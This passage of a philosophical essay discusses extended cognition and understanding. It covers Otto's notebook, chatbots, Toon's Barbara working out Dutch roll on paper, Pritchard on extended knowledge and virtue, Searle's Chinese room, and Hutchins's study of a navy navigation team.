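Philosophers disagree about whether research could settle the matter. Clark and Chalmers say that choosing extended cognition is more than a choice of words because it changes how scientists investigate thinking. Rupert accepts effect on research as a test, but he thinks embedded cognition passes it too, because it can give the tool the same importance in an explanation without moving the boundary of the mind. Other things being equal, he says, we should keep the less radical theory. The philosopher Mark Sprevak doubts that the test can decide between the two views, because when one explains a finding well, the other can usually offer an explanation about as good. For example, both predict that the pupil will make more mistakes without paper.

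### Running the conditions over four tools

If a tool fails the conditions badly, even people who believe in extended minds would not count its contents as the user's beliefs, so the dispute doesn't need to be settled first. It still matters for tools that pass. The table below applies the glue and trust conditions, along with past endorsement, to four familiar tools.

| Tool | Reliably at hand and used | Easy to reach | Automatically believed | Endorsed in the past |
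|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, he wrote each entry because he accepted it |
| A calculator that its owner always carries | Yes, for hard sums | Yes | Usually | No, if the sum is new to her |
| A search engine | Depends on the user | Partly, since she has to choose among results | Not if she compares sources | No, for pages that she has never read |
| A chatbot | Depends on the user and on the service staying available | Usually, though the wording of the question matters | Not if she checks the answers | No, for newly generated answers |

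The calculator's failure to meet the conditions matters less than it seems to, because the conditions are for stored beliefs and a calculator carries out a process. Its owner doesn't believe the answer to a hard sum before she presses the keys, but the calculator could still be part of her thinking while she uses it.

Search engines are a stronger candidate than they were in 1998, because many people now carry one everywhere and consult it constantly. For them, it may meet the requirement of being at hand and used. It still fails the trust requirement if the user compares several pages before deciding what to believe, as a careful person does. If she trusts the first result without question, only the requirement of past endorsement rules out the conclusion that she already believes millions of things she has never heard of. A page she once read, accepted and bookmarked for later use is a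 better candidate, and is close to an entry in Otto's notebook.

### Chatbots

A chatbot's answers fail the test of past endorsement in a more basic way. If the planner asks one why some mixed neighbourhoods stay mixed and it writes a new paragraph in reply, she can't have endorsed that paragraph in the past. It's also hard to say what her belief would have consisted of before she asked. Rupert notes that defenders of extended belief have in mind an explicit record of what is believed, such as the text in the notebook. The planner had no such text, and she might have received a different explanation if she had worded her question differently.

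Generating new content differs from remembering, even though human memory also rebuilds much of what it recalls. When Inga reconstructs where the museum is, she starts from something she once learned, but the planner may never have learned anything about mixed neighbourhoods. The planner's decision last year to trust the chatbot in general doesn't make it part of her mind, since Otto could make the same decision about directory assistance.

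Once she has read the paragraph, she has an ordinary belief if she accepts and remembers it. If she accepts it, saves it in a file and relies on that file as Otto relies on his notebook, she may have an extended belief. The file would then serve as her notebook, and the chatbot would only have helped to supply its contents.

Perhaps the chatbot is part of her thinking, like the button in Tetris, even though its answers aren't among her beliefs beforehand. To apply the parity principle, we imagine the same process going on in her head, with an implant that supplies a finished paragraph whenever she wonders about something. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel whose narrator, Zhang, can draw information from a computer system without being plugged into it, and who asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" People may well hesitate to call the implant's paragraph her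 own thinking for the same reason, and the principle gives a clear answer only where they don't hesitate.

How she uses the tool also matters. A writer who drafts a sentence, gets a suggestion, rejects half of it and redrafts is in the kind of two-way exchange that Clark and Chalmers describe. Someone who pastes in an exam question and hands in the reply has hardly any such exchange.

Clark is open to including such systems. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which readily take in resources from outside biology, and that remembering this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the biological core knows, and that he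 expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I." A general-purpose chatbot that knows nothing about its user may not meet this condition. Clark doesn't regard extension as good or bad in itself. New Scientist reports his concern that people who rely on generative AI and other online services make themselves vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

Personalisation would help with some of the conditions. If an assistant searches the planner's own notes, the passages it finds could meet the requirement of past endorsement, because she once accepted them. A new conclusion that the assistant draws from them would not, even if it were true and followed from what she had written.

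Clark has worked on a system of roughly this design, but with a different question in mind. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark describe Digital Andy, a language model connected to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, cut into short passages. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the text that the model receives. The model's internal settings don't change. Because the model with its database looks a little like Otto with his notebook, Smart and colleagues ask whether the *model* is an extended system, and they conclude that it isn't. Their verdict shows that someone who thinks notebooks can be parts of minds needn't say the same of every store that a system consults. It leaves open whether Digital Andy could be part of the mind of a person who consults it.

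Other philosophers doubt that "extension" is a good word for what generative AI does to its users. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (2025), argue that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' mental activity and so risks reducing it. *The AI extended student mind*, an opinion piece by a philosophy teacher, describes students who had learned about Clark and Chalmers in class and called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds. The teacher replies that it often removes the struggle that makes education worthwhile. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category, "midtended" cognition, for drawing and writing with generative AI, and defines it by relating intention to extension. The risks it discusses include creative atrophy and alienation.

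The two objections about education show that even if a chatbot were part of someone's mind, that person might not be learning or doing much. They don't by themselves show that the chatbot is outside the user's mind, because a calculator also removes a struggle, and Otto's notebook replaces memory he has lost.

The condition of automatic belief makes this worse, because a chatbot comes closer to being part of a user's mind if she never checks what it tells her. That is an uncomfortable result for anyone whose job is to oversee an AI system. The planner reads out whatever her system produces, always has it to hand and never doubts it. She meets the glue and trust conditions about as well as Otto does, and lacks only past endorsement. If we dropped that requirement, she would have a vast stock of beliefs about cities, but she could hold them all without seeing how any of them bears on the others.

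## Decide whether understanding can lie outside the head

Suppose Otto takes an interest in planes. He copies Bernoulli's principle into his notebook, adds the measurements of a 747's wing, and opens the notebook whenever the subject comes up. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, he now believes everything on the page. But he is no better off than Tom was after hearing Barbara's explanation, because he can't see how the facts are connected. He could add a line saying that the difference in pressure pushes the wing up, but that would only give him one more sentence to connect with the others. Grasping a connection seems to be something that a person does, even when a notebook stores the fact that the connection exists.

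The Roman millionaire Calvisius Sabinus had such a poor memory that he sometimes forgot the name of Achilles, so he bought slaves who learned poetry by heart and stood at the end of his couch at dinner parties to feed him verses. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, starts from this story and asks whether someone who stores facts outside her head knows them or only knows how to find them. Wheeler says she knows the facts if the store is part of her mind, but only knows how to find them if her mind just uses the store. In either case, Sabinus could have every line of the *Iliad* on call and still not understand why Achilles stops fighting.

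In *A Partial Defense of Extended Knowledge*, Brogaard (2014) denies that a notebook or an iPhone can be part of a belief, but she thinks that knowing how to do something, such as swim, extends beyond the head. If understanding is more like a skill than a set of beliefs, someone could deny that Otto believes what is in his notebook and still hold that understanding can lie partly outside the head.

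Toon agrees that an argument for extended belief doesn't lead straight to extended understanding, so he offers a separate one.

### Barbara and the Dutch roll

This time Tom asks Barbara why planes experience Dutch roll, a swaying motion they can fall into in turbulence. A crosswind might swing the plane's nose to the left. The right wing then gets more lift, so the plane rolls left. The nose swings back and overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. In the lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT, the equations fill a page, and four pairs of drawings show a single cycle from above and from behind.

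Barbara once attended lectures on Dutch roll, and she remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane. But to answer Tom, she writes down simplified equations on paper, sketches a plane tilted to one side, and draws small arrows around the wings to show how she expects the plane to move. Then she sketches its position a moment later, and perhaps a rough graph of how the angle of the wings changes. Without paper she could still recite the principles and the facts, but she couldn't work through the steps that connect them. She might not even be able to say roughly what difference a change would make until she had written out the equations and crossed out the terms too small to matter.

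Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll. She knows the facts and principles and sees how they fit together, which is what most philosophers require for understanding, though she does some of the fitting together on paper. Philosophers use "seeing" and "grasping" as metaphors, but Barbara literally looks at her arrows and moves a pen. Toon concludes that her understanding is a state of her brain, her body and the sheet of paper together.

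This state is temporary. Toon borrows Wilson and Clark's term "transient extended cognitive system" for a combination of person and tools that forms to solve a problem and then breaks up. Someone who does crosswords may form such a system every day by jumbling letters on whatever scrap of paper is nearby. Unlike Otto, who carries his notebook everywhere, Barbara doesn't have to carry paper, because she can find some almost anywhere, even at an airport.

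If Toon is right, learning to understand something is partly learning to work with its equations and diagrams. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described it as internalising a theory's patterns of argument, but Toon thinks we should be careful with the word "internalising".

Barbara is an invented character, and Toon says that only empirical work could show whether real scientists think as she does. He also claims that she understands Dutch roll although she needs paper, and that part of her understanding is on the paper. One of these claims could be true without the other.

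### Which replies depend on extended cognition

Critics could say that Barbara is only following a procedure by rote. Her ability to deal with swept-back wings counts against this, and Toon adds that someone could memorise a whole procedure, carry it out in her head without props, and still not understand it. Needing props is therefore different from following steps blindly. This reply works, and people who think the mind is confined to the head can accept it too.

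A critic might object that Barbara draws only to show Tom what she has already worked out in her head. Toon replies that this denies the main claim of research on thinking with tools, that paper can change the reasoning itself. That is a weak answer to anyone who doubts the research. Toon's simpler answer is that, in his story, Barbara can't connect the principles with the facts until she has paper, so she can't have connected them before she started drawing. Defenders of embedded cognition can accept this too.

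Or perhaps Barbara has forgotten the explanation and is rediscovering it. The paper would then be part of her inquiry, and the understanding would come afterwards, inside her head. Toon thinks this objection would also rule out ordinary cases of understanding. Even with nothing to write on, Barbara may need a moment's thought before she can say why planes fly, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't understood it until then. Otherwise people would stop understanding a subject whenever they stopped thinking about it. This reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on where the mind ends. Toon does grant that if someone has to think for half an hour before answering, we might wonder whether she had understood at all.

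People feel the "aha" of insight in their heads or bodies, which may be one reason to think that understanding must be there too. Toon answers, much as de Regt would, that the feeling isn't the understanding. This answer removes one reason to think understanding is in the head, but it gives no reason to think that any of it is outside.

An anonymous referee suggested an objection that gives Toon more trouble. On this view, Barbara has an implicit understanding of Dutch roll before she draws anything, because she is disposed to grasp it when conditions are right. Drawing leads her to grasp it, and from then on her understanding is entirely in her head, so she could throw the paper away. The paper is a condition for her success, just as oxygen in the room is. Toon asks why we should assume that the contents of the page ever get copied into her head.

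That is a fair question, but a critic could just as fairly ask why we should assume that they don't. Oxygen is a poor comparison, since a misplaced arrow would lead Barbara to a wrong conclusion and oxygen has no such effect on what she concludes. But a misprinted map can also send a walker the wrong way without being part of the walker's mind, so this reply will mostly convince people who already accept extended cognition. We could learn more by taking the finished drawing away and asking Barbara why the plane rolls. She has some of the grasp in her head if she can still explain it, but probably not if she has to draw it all again.

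Toon's treatment of Tom, who has only the web address of an aeronautics course, is also less secure. To deny that Tom understands, Toon argues that the course is unlikely to meet the glue and trust conditions. But Barbara's sheet of paper fits those conditions badly too, because it is blank when Tom asks his question and so contains nothing for her to believe. Toon could say that the conditions apply only to stored facts, which Barbara keeps in her head. It would be simpler to say that Tom still has to learn aeronautics, whereas Barbara is using what she has already learned. This would distinguish them without any theory of extended minds.

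So Toon makes a good case that Barbara understands Dutch roll and a weaker case that part of her understanding is on the paper. He doesn't claim to have settled the second point, but he thinks understanding is a promising example for people who believe in extended cognition, because people disagree about Otto but not about Barbara. However, people who agree that Barbara understands could still disagree completely about where her understanding is, so this advantage looks smaller than it first appears.

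The argument seems to have drawn little direct reply. Toon (2024) has since argued in *Minds, materials and metaphors* that defenders of the extended mind would do better to treat mental states as useful fictions. If they did, they might worry less about where Barbara's understanding is located and more about when it is useful to say she has it.

### Pritchard on what can't be extended

Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, assumes that cognition can extend beyond the head and thinks that knowledge can too. On the account he favours, a person knows something when she gets it right through an ability that is properly integrated with the rest of her thinking. Eyesight is one such ability. What she sees brings back memories, the memories change where she looks next, and she may stop and check if what she sees conflicts with what she remembers. A phone could be integrated in the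 same way if she used it as fluently as her own memory. She wouldn't need an independent reason to trust it, just as most people don't have one for trusting their eyes.

Pritchard doesn't think that intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, can be extended. People acquire these traits through reflection, and the traits involve a love of the truth. He imagines someone who carries a device that questions her when she seems to be jumping to a conclusion. After a while she uses it so smoothly that it becomes part of an extended ability to catch hasty judgements. But she may have acquired only a habit. To have the virtue, she must want the truth and endorse the habit for that reason. Pritchard argues that once she does, she is deliberately using a device that she has satisfied herself is helpful, so the device is an instrument again and she deserves almost all the credit.

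The last step of this argument is doubtful. Inga could check how well she remembers addresses, decide that her memory is good, and rely on it for that reason, and it would still be part of her mind. *What 'Extended Me' knows* (2015) discusses a similar tension between treating a tool as part of the knower and treating it as something the knower examines. Its proposed solution is that much of the checking is unconscious, so a person could be careful with a tool without treating it as something separate. Still, Pritchard seems right that no device can care about the truth on its owner's behalf.

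His conclusion doesn't refute Toon, because virtue and understanding are different. A lazy engineer with no curiosity may understand Dutch roll well. But Pritchard's test for extension is a problem for the example. He expects people to use an extended tool about as fluently and unreflectively as they use memory, and Barbara stares at her equations, annotates them and crosses things out, which sounds more like using an instrument. If so, the literal seeing and grasping that Toon emphasises may count against his view that the paper is part of her understanding, though not against the view that she understands.

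Pritchard also describes a child with wearable technology, or perhaps an implant, that instantly gives her any fact she wants. By his account, she may know far more than her parents did. But she never questions these facts or uses them to find anything else out, and he thinks an education system that produced such a child would be seriously deficient. For him, the problem is her lack of intellectual virtue. One could also say, more simply, that nothing in his description suggests she understands any of the facts she knows.

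*Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a conference talk from April 2026, applies the same reasoning to AI. It predicts that students will find using AI as natural as using their own memory, and will be less inclined to develop abilities that AI can replace. It concludes that AI can be at most a tool for cultivating intellectual virtues, since students can't offload them.

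### Taking somebody's word for it

Tom believed everything Barbara told him about lift but still didn't understand how it worked. Epistemologists have traditionally taken such cases to show that telling someone something can give them knowledge but not understanding.

*Testifying Understanding* (2015) argues that there are exceptions, which it calls easy understanding. Some matters are so simple that anyone who hears about them understands, and others are complicated but easy for a particular expert. If a friend says that the picnic is off because of the rain, nobody needs the connection explained. But the listener can make the connection at once only because she already knows what rain does to picnics, so the exception may be only apparent. An expert can similarly get understanding from a sentence that gives a beginner only a fact.

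Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, asks whether a chatbot could give its users understanding. She assumes that understanding takes more than knowing a correct explanation, and depends on how well all of a person's thinking on a subject fits together. A good teacher therefore has to work out how the student sees the subject. If knowing a correct explanation were enough, she says, a sufficiently accurate chatbot could trivially give users understanding by supplying one.

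Her example is a school trip to Lake Constance, where a student sees wild flamingos and guesses that they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher says there is no zoo nearby and suggests climate change as the cause. She points out that the group is wearing shirts in mid-November and reminds the student of the green parrots in the school courtyard the week before. The student had already made all these observations but hadn't connected them.

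Malfatti then told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen flamingos at Lake Constance. It offered three possible explanations (migration, escape and deliberate release) and suggested asking the local wildlife authorities. She was impressed, and judged that an average reader would very likely gain some understanding from the reply. This is thin evidence about readers, because she assessed the reply herself and didn't test anyone, and newer systems have long since overtaken the one she used. The reply also did less than her imaginary teacher, who built her explanation from what the student had noticed. Malfatti explains in a note why this matters. If a child believes that a ball falls because of gravity, replacing that belief with a sentence about the curvature of spacetime would give her a truth she can't use.

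A person who learns from a chatbot as the student learns from the teacher gains her own understanding and keeps it after she closes the laptop. Barbara, by contrast, needs her paper every time she thinks about Dutch roll. An AI system can be used in either way, so it isn't enough to say that someone understands something "through" AI.

### Handing Barbara's work to software

Suppose software gradually takes over what Barbara does with her pen. At first she draws the diagrams herself. Then software draws them, and she reads the explanation off the screen. Later it also answers her what-if questions, and finally it chooses the questions. Suppose too that she can't do what the software does for her. If she could, she would be like the expert on Schelling's checkerboard who borrows an AI system and still understands segregation.

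The positions stop crediting her at different points. Some of these verdicts are inferences from what their defenders say about other cases.

| Position | When Barbara loses credit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Toon's extended view | When software answers her what-if questions | She no longer connects the principles with the facts, on paper or in her head |
| Understanding as a grasp in the person's mind | When software answers, unless she sees why the answer is right | Otherwise she is taking the software's word |
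| Understanding as an ability to draw inferences | When software answers, even if she can follow what it says | She can't work out a new case herself |
| Pritchard on knowledge | Never, if the software is reliable and properly integrated with her thinking | Knowledge can be extended |
| Pritchard on intellectual virtue | When software chooses the questions, if she just accepts what it delivers | She no longer inquires |
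| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Never, but they credit her and the software together | The pair still makes correct what-if inferences |

On most positions, Barbara still counts as understanding when software does the drawing. Many people can follow a diagram they couldn't have drawn. She still has to see that the starboard wing gets more lift because the nose has swung to port, and the picture only makes this easier. Toon would probably credit her with understanding, since he is inclined to do so in some cases even for someone who needs a prompt card to recall the equations. But if Barbara can see that an arrow points to port and has no idea why, she is reading the picture the way Tom reads out a sentence.

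The larger change comes when software answers the what-if questions. Toon defended Barbara against the charge of rote procedure by saying that she could apply the principles to swept-back wings herself, but now the software does this for her. She could still meet his formal conditions, because the software could be always at hand, easy to use and automatically believed, and she could answer without Tom's hesitation. However, she would no longer fit his description of what she does. He credits her with understanding because she makes and inspects drawings to connect one thing with another, and now she makes no connections. He could reply that the software has become part of her, so the connections it makes are hers, but then it would be hard to explain why the planner who reads out answers about cities doesn't understand segregation.

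Barbara may still learn something from the answers. Suppose she asks about swept-back wings, and the software replies that Dutch roll tends to be worse, because the wing that swings forward meets the air more squarely and gets more extra lift than a straight wing would. She couldn't have worked this out herself, but she knows enough about lift to see at once why it is true, so she has gained some of the expert's easy understanding. Tom could read the same reply and learn only a fact. People who think of understanding as an ability would wait to see whether Barbara can answer the next question, say about wings with less sweep, without the software. If she can, she has gained the ability as well.

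If Barbara can't follow the answers, she has to rely on the software, so it matters whether the software has anything like a grasp of the subject. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a doctor who gets an intriguing diagnosis from an AI model and needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or is only parroting medical language. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers can find signs of something like understanding inside such models. For example, a model may stop relying on memorised facts and develop a compact mechanism that connects them. Such evidence could give Barbara a better reason to trust the answers, but it wouldn't make the understanding hers.

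She may also become very good at getting answers out of the software. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart ties one kind of understanding to skills a person is responsible for having, and he counts something as a skill only if the person can learn it and has some control over when to use it. Asking good questions of a program could qualify. But it would most naturally count as understanding what she can do with the program, and she could understand that well while understanding little about planes.

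When software also chooses the questions, Barbara is close to Pritchard's child, who receives facts and never looks for any. But choosing questions isn't necessary for understanding. A student in an oral exam answers questions that the examiner chose, and this doesn't count against her understanding. If software had chosen the questions and Barbara had still worked out the answers, she could have understood Dutch roll as well as before. She would lose practice in noticing what needs explaining, but people can learn to do that with help. Naeem (2025), in *Teaching Skills and Intellectual Virtues with Generative AI*, proposes an AI tutor that teaches students to question well, and argues that it could deepen their understanding.

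According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, Barbara and the software together understand Dutch roll just as well when she only reads out correct answers as they did when she drew every arrow herself. But by then she contributes almost nothing to that understanding, as anyone who relied on her without the software would soon discover.

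## Separate what the whole system understands from what the person understands

Even if Barbara and her software together understand Dutch roll, it doesn't follow that Barbara does. A choir can sing a four-note chord, though no singer in it can. People easily mistake the system's understanding for the person's, perhaps because the person is the part of the system they talk to. The philosopher John Searle's most famous example shows why this is a mistake, although he devised it to argue that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program.

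### The man in the Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but most people would say he didn't, and Schank's programs could give answers of the same kind.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back when he sees symbols of certain shapes. He doesn't know that they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native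 speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and does so equally well. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and ranks his French above his German, but he understands the Chinese stories "not at all".

The usual objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, since the system is now just a part of the man.

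That conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Searle suggests, because a part can have abilities that the whole person lacks. A man's immune system can fight off a virus he has never heard of. Searle considers a version of the reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if suitable inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands things too. A defender of the system could respond that a stomach, unlike the Chinese subsystem, can't answer questions about a restaurant.

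We don't have to settle whether the room understands Chinese, because both sides agree that the man inside doesn't. Proponents of the systems reply grant this and object, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, that Searle directs our attention to the wrong agent. So even someone who thinks the room understands Chinese has to deny that the only person in it does, although he handles every symbol and carries out every step.

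In Searle's answer about memorising, the man has the whole rulebook inside his head and still doesn't understand Chinese. He could answer what-if questions in Chinese, such as whether the customer would have left a tip for a better hamburger. If somebody asked him the same question in English, he wouldn't know he had heard of the customer. If somebody handed him a Chinese note saying the building was on fire, he would write a sensible reply and stay where he was. His answers fit together but have no connection to anything else he knows or does.

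Nobody could memorise such a rulebook, and we should be a little wary of our intuitions about impossible feats. But singers do something similar on a small scale when they learn a role by sound in a language they don't speak. The city planner could do it too, by memorising some of her machine's stored answers. She would no longer need the machine for those questions, but she would understand segregation no better than before.

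### Finding a ship's position

Someone on the bridge of a large ship can understand most of the work while doing very little of it, unlike the man in the Chinese room, who does all the work without understanding any of it.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins became interested in ships' bridges while riding a ship into port, when the navigation team caught his attention. His resulting book, *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995), describes how a team on a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, guided it through San Diego harbour.

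Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the procedure. Up to ten people work out the ship's position, usually once every three minutes. It goes roughly like this:

1. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a device called an alidade. It lines up the view with a scale driven by the gyrocompass, so each sailor can simply read off the landmark's bearing, which is its direction measured clockwise from north.
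2. The sailors report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws it as a line on the chart.
4. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it.

Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise the whole team and interpret the chart.

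A sailor at the alidade has to recognise a landmark, read a number at the right moment and say it without talking over anyone. He doesn't need to know where the ship is. The plotter has to line up a ruler and may never look out of the window. Hutchins argues that each of these tools gives its user a different and easier problem, rather than amplifying any of the user's abilities. A hoey, for example, lets the plotter work without trigonometry rather than making the plotter better at it.

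The engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed an early version of this idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that what people can do depends on a whole system made up of a person, the language, tools and methods they use, and their training in them. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that people wrote more slowly and less neatly with it. His claim was about the system's performance, which he was trying to improve. He also hoped that better tools would bring better comprehension, but he didn't separate what the trained person comprehends from what the system gets done.

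On the *Palau*, that separation is fairly easy to make. Keller and Bazerman report that no one person is aware of everything happening at any moment, but that the senior members may understand everybody's work and how it fits together. The navigator doesn't know what the sailor on the port side is looking at right now, but she knows what a bearing is, why the team needs three of them, and what it means if the triangle comes out large. The whole team carries out the task, but one person may understand much of it.

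The navy's way of training people helps individual crew members understand the team's work. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which draws on Hutchins, navigation staff move up through increasingly difficult jobs, so they can advise the people below them and do their tasks if necessary. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier article by Hutchins, reports his view that this overlap in knowledge makes the team robust when one member fails. If the navy had kept each person in one job, the team might still have calculated the ship's position accurately on an ordinary day without anyone aboard understanding how.

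### When the gyrocompass failed

As the *Palau* was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. The sailors could still measure a landmark's angle from the ship's bow, called its relative bearing, but they could no longer read its direction from true north. For that, the team had to add up four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

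The compass heading is the direction the bow points according to a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the pull of the ship's metal on the compass, and it changes as the ship turns. Variation corrects for the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on the ship's location. Corrections to the east are positive and those to the west are negative, and if the total exceeds 360°, the navigator subtracts 360°.

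In an invented example, the compass reads 40°, the deviation is 2° east, the variation is 14° east, and a lighthouse is 110° clockwise from the bow. The lighthouse's true bearing is then 40 + 2 + 14 + 110 = 166°. This calculation is easy to do once, but the team needed it for three landmarks at a time, and again a few minutes later. Sign errors are also easy to make. One exercise in The Nautical Almanac's *Compass Conversions* requires the student to find eight different figures for a single ship and a single lighthouse.

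A better way to do the sum is to add the first three numbers only once, since they describe the ship and are the same for every landmark sighted at that moment. Their total is the ship's true heading, here 56°, and each landmark then needs only one more addition. Three bearings take five additions this way instead of nine. The team can also divide the work naturally, with one person keeping the heading up to date while another adds the relative bearings.

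In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how the team went through a "rather chaotic search" before settling into a stable arrangement. According to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to his chapter on the episode, the team tried 13 different orders for adding the terms, and no overall picture of the team's work guided the changes. Some of the changes seem to have come from conscious thought, but the new division of the sum emerged because each person adapted to what his own part of the job seemed to require. The result looked like something a good designer would have planned. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, though they may have learned it afterwards.

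"Discovered" is a strong word for this. People crossing a field can wear a convenient path that nobody planned, and nobody would say that they had jointly understood the geometry. The crew's case is less extreme, because they had to know that the four numbers add up to a bearing, and somebody must have known why. But nobody needed to understand why the new arrangement worked better than earlier ones. Hutchins gives good evidence that a group can arrive at an efficient method that none of its members has thought of. He doesn't show that the group understood the method, since the episode doesn't include the group working out, say, how the method would have to change if the recorder fell ill.

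The sum is also a good test of who understands what. Suppose the ship turns right until the lighthouse is 100° from the bow. If the ship has hardly moved, the lighthouse's true bearing should still be 166°, because the heading has increased by as much as the relative bearing has decreased. The compass now reads 49°, and the deviation on the new heading is 3°. A sailor who adds the numbers by rote and keeps using the old deviation of 2° will get 165°. A sailor who understands the sum will know that the turn didn't change the true bearing, and will look for the cause of the 1° error.

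### What a group can know or understand

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science who admired Hutchins's work, accepted in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007) that people and instruments can form a single system that produces knowledge, but held that only the people in the system know anything. Knowing, in the ordinary sense, involves being conscious, having beliefs and being responsible for what one claims. It is strange to say such things of a system that includes a telescope and several computers, and Giere saw no need to, because we can explain how the system produces its results without treating it as another knower.

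The sociologist Bruno Latour goes much further in the other direction. In his contribution to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, he claims that thinking on the ship belongs to the team, so it makes no sense for a sailor to say "I compute". He extends this to science, where in his view laboratories think and individual minds don't. No sailor computes the ship's position alone, but the navigator could sensibly say "I understand how we compute it", and the sailor at the alidade perhaps couldn't. Latour's way of talking would leave us unable to describe this difference, and we need it to decide which of them to put in charge.

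Giere's view fits the ship well. The team and its instruments work out the ship's position, and the navigator learns it by looking at the chart. Understanding is harder to pass on, as Tom found, so a system might produce a correct explanation that none of the people in it can follow. If we apply Giere's distinction to understanding, nobody would understand that explanation, however well the system works. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who credit a scientist and her model jointly, could say that the system understands it.

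Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, offers a finer division for research teams, with three levels:

- In socially facilitated knowledge, other people help, but the success is still due largely to the person's own unextended abilities.
- In socially extended knowledge, other people's thinking becomes part of a process that belongs to one person, and she is the one who knows.
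- In distributed knowledge, the credit goes to the group itself, and the group's knowledge is more than the sum of what its members know.

Pritchard doesn't deny that the third kind exists, but he argues that a team's success doesn't prove it, because either of the first two might explain the success just as well. He says anyone who believes in a group knower must rule those two out, which seems fair. On the *Palau*, the navigator relies on what the sailors tell her, but supervising them and reading the chart takes skill, so we can credit her with knowing the ship's position without supposing that the bridge knows it too.

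He requires only that a person's own ability play a significant part, not necessarily the largest, in her getting things right. This condition allows us to know things because an expert told us, but it would be too weak for understanding, since Tom met it when he sensibly trusted Barbara.

Other philosophers do tie understanding to groups. Rice (2022), in *Scientific Representation and Understanding*, argues that communities of scientists produce it over long periods, using models that conflict with each other. He thinks that even what a model represents depends on the community. Physicists take a model of a gas to describe averages, such as pressure and temperature, and not the path of any one particle. A newcomer can't change this by deciding to read the model differently. Rice makes a good case that nobody could have reached our present understanding of gases alone. But one person can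 have understanding that it took a community to produce. A physics student who learns why a heated gas expands understands it herself, even though she has benefited from centuries of other people's work.

On the simplest account, a group understands something when most of its members do, so it can't understand anything that none of them does. The more interesting accounts treat the group itself as capable of understanding. The company that builds the 747 is a plausible example. Barbara understands the wings, and her colleagues understand the engines, the hydraulics and the landing gear. If someone asks what would happen if the engines were heavier, no single engineer can answer fully, but together they can. One works out the extra load on the wing, another works out the effect on take-off, and they correct each other where their results disagree. The group grasps how the plane's parts depend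 on each other in more detail than any member does, and it can use that grasp to answer new questions, so it understands the plane by the definition we started with.

Still, each connection that the company understands is probably one that somebody there understands. An engineer sees how engine weight affects the wing, and a project manager sees, in outline, how the wing affects everything else. Convincing cases of a group grasping a connection that no member grasps are much harder to find. The *Palau*'s new division of labour comes about as close as any, but it is doubtful that the crew grasped anything there. So a group can very likely understand more than any of its members, but probably by combining pieces that its members understand. Whatever we decide about the company, its payroll staff don't learn how wings work by being employed there, though people do tend to mistake what their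 group knows for what they know themselves.

### When the inference holds

If a whole system understands something, we can sometimes conclude that the person using it does too. This is true of the pupil with her sheet of paper and the navigator, but not of the man in the Chinese room or the planner. The amount of work each person does can't explain the difference, because the man does all of it and the navigator does little. The amount they carry in their heads can't explain it either, because the man can memorise the whole rulebook.

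We can reasonably infer from the whole system's understanding that the person understands too if she can use her own grasp of the subject to direct the system, question its results and correct its work.

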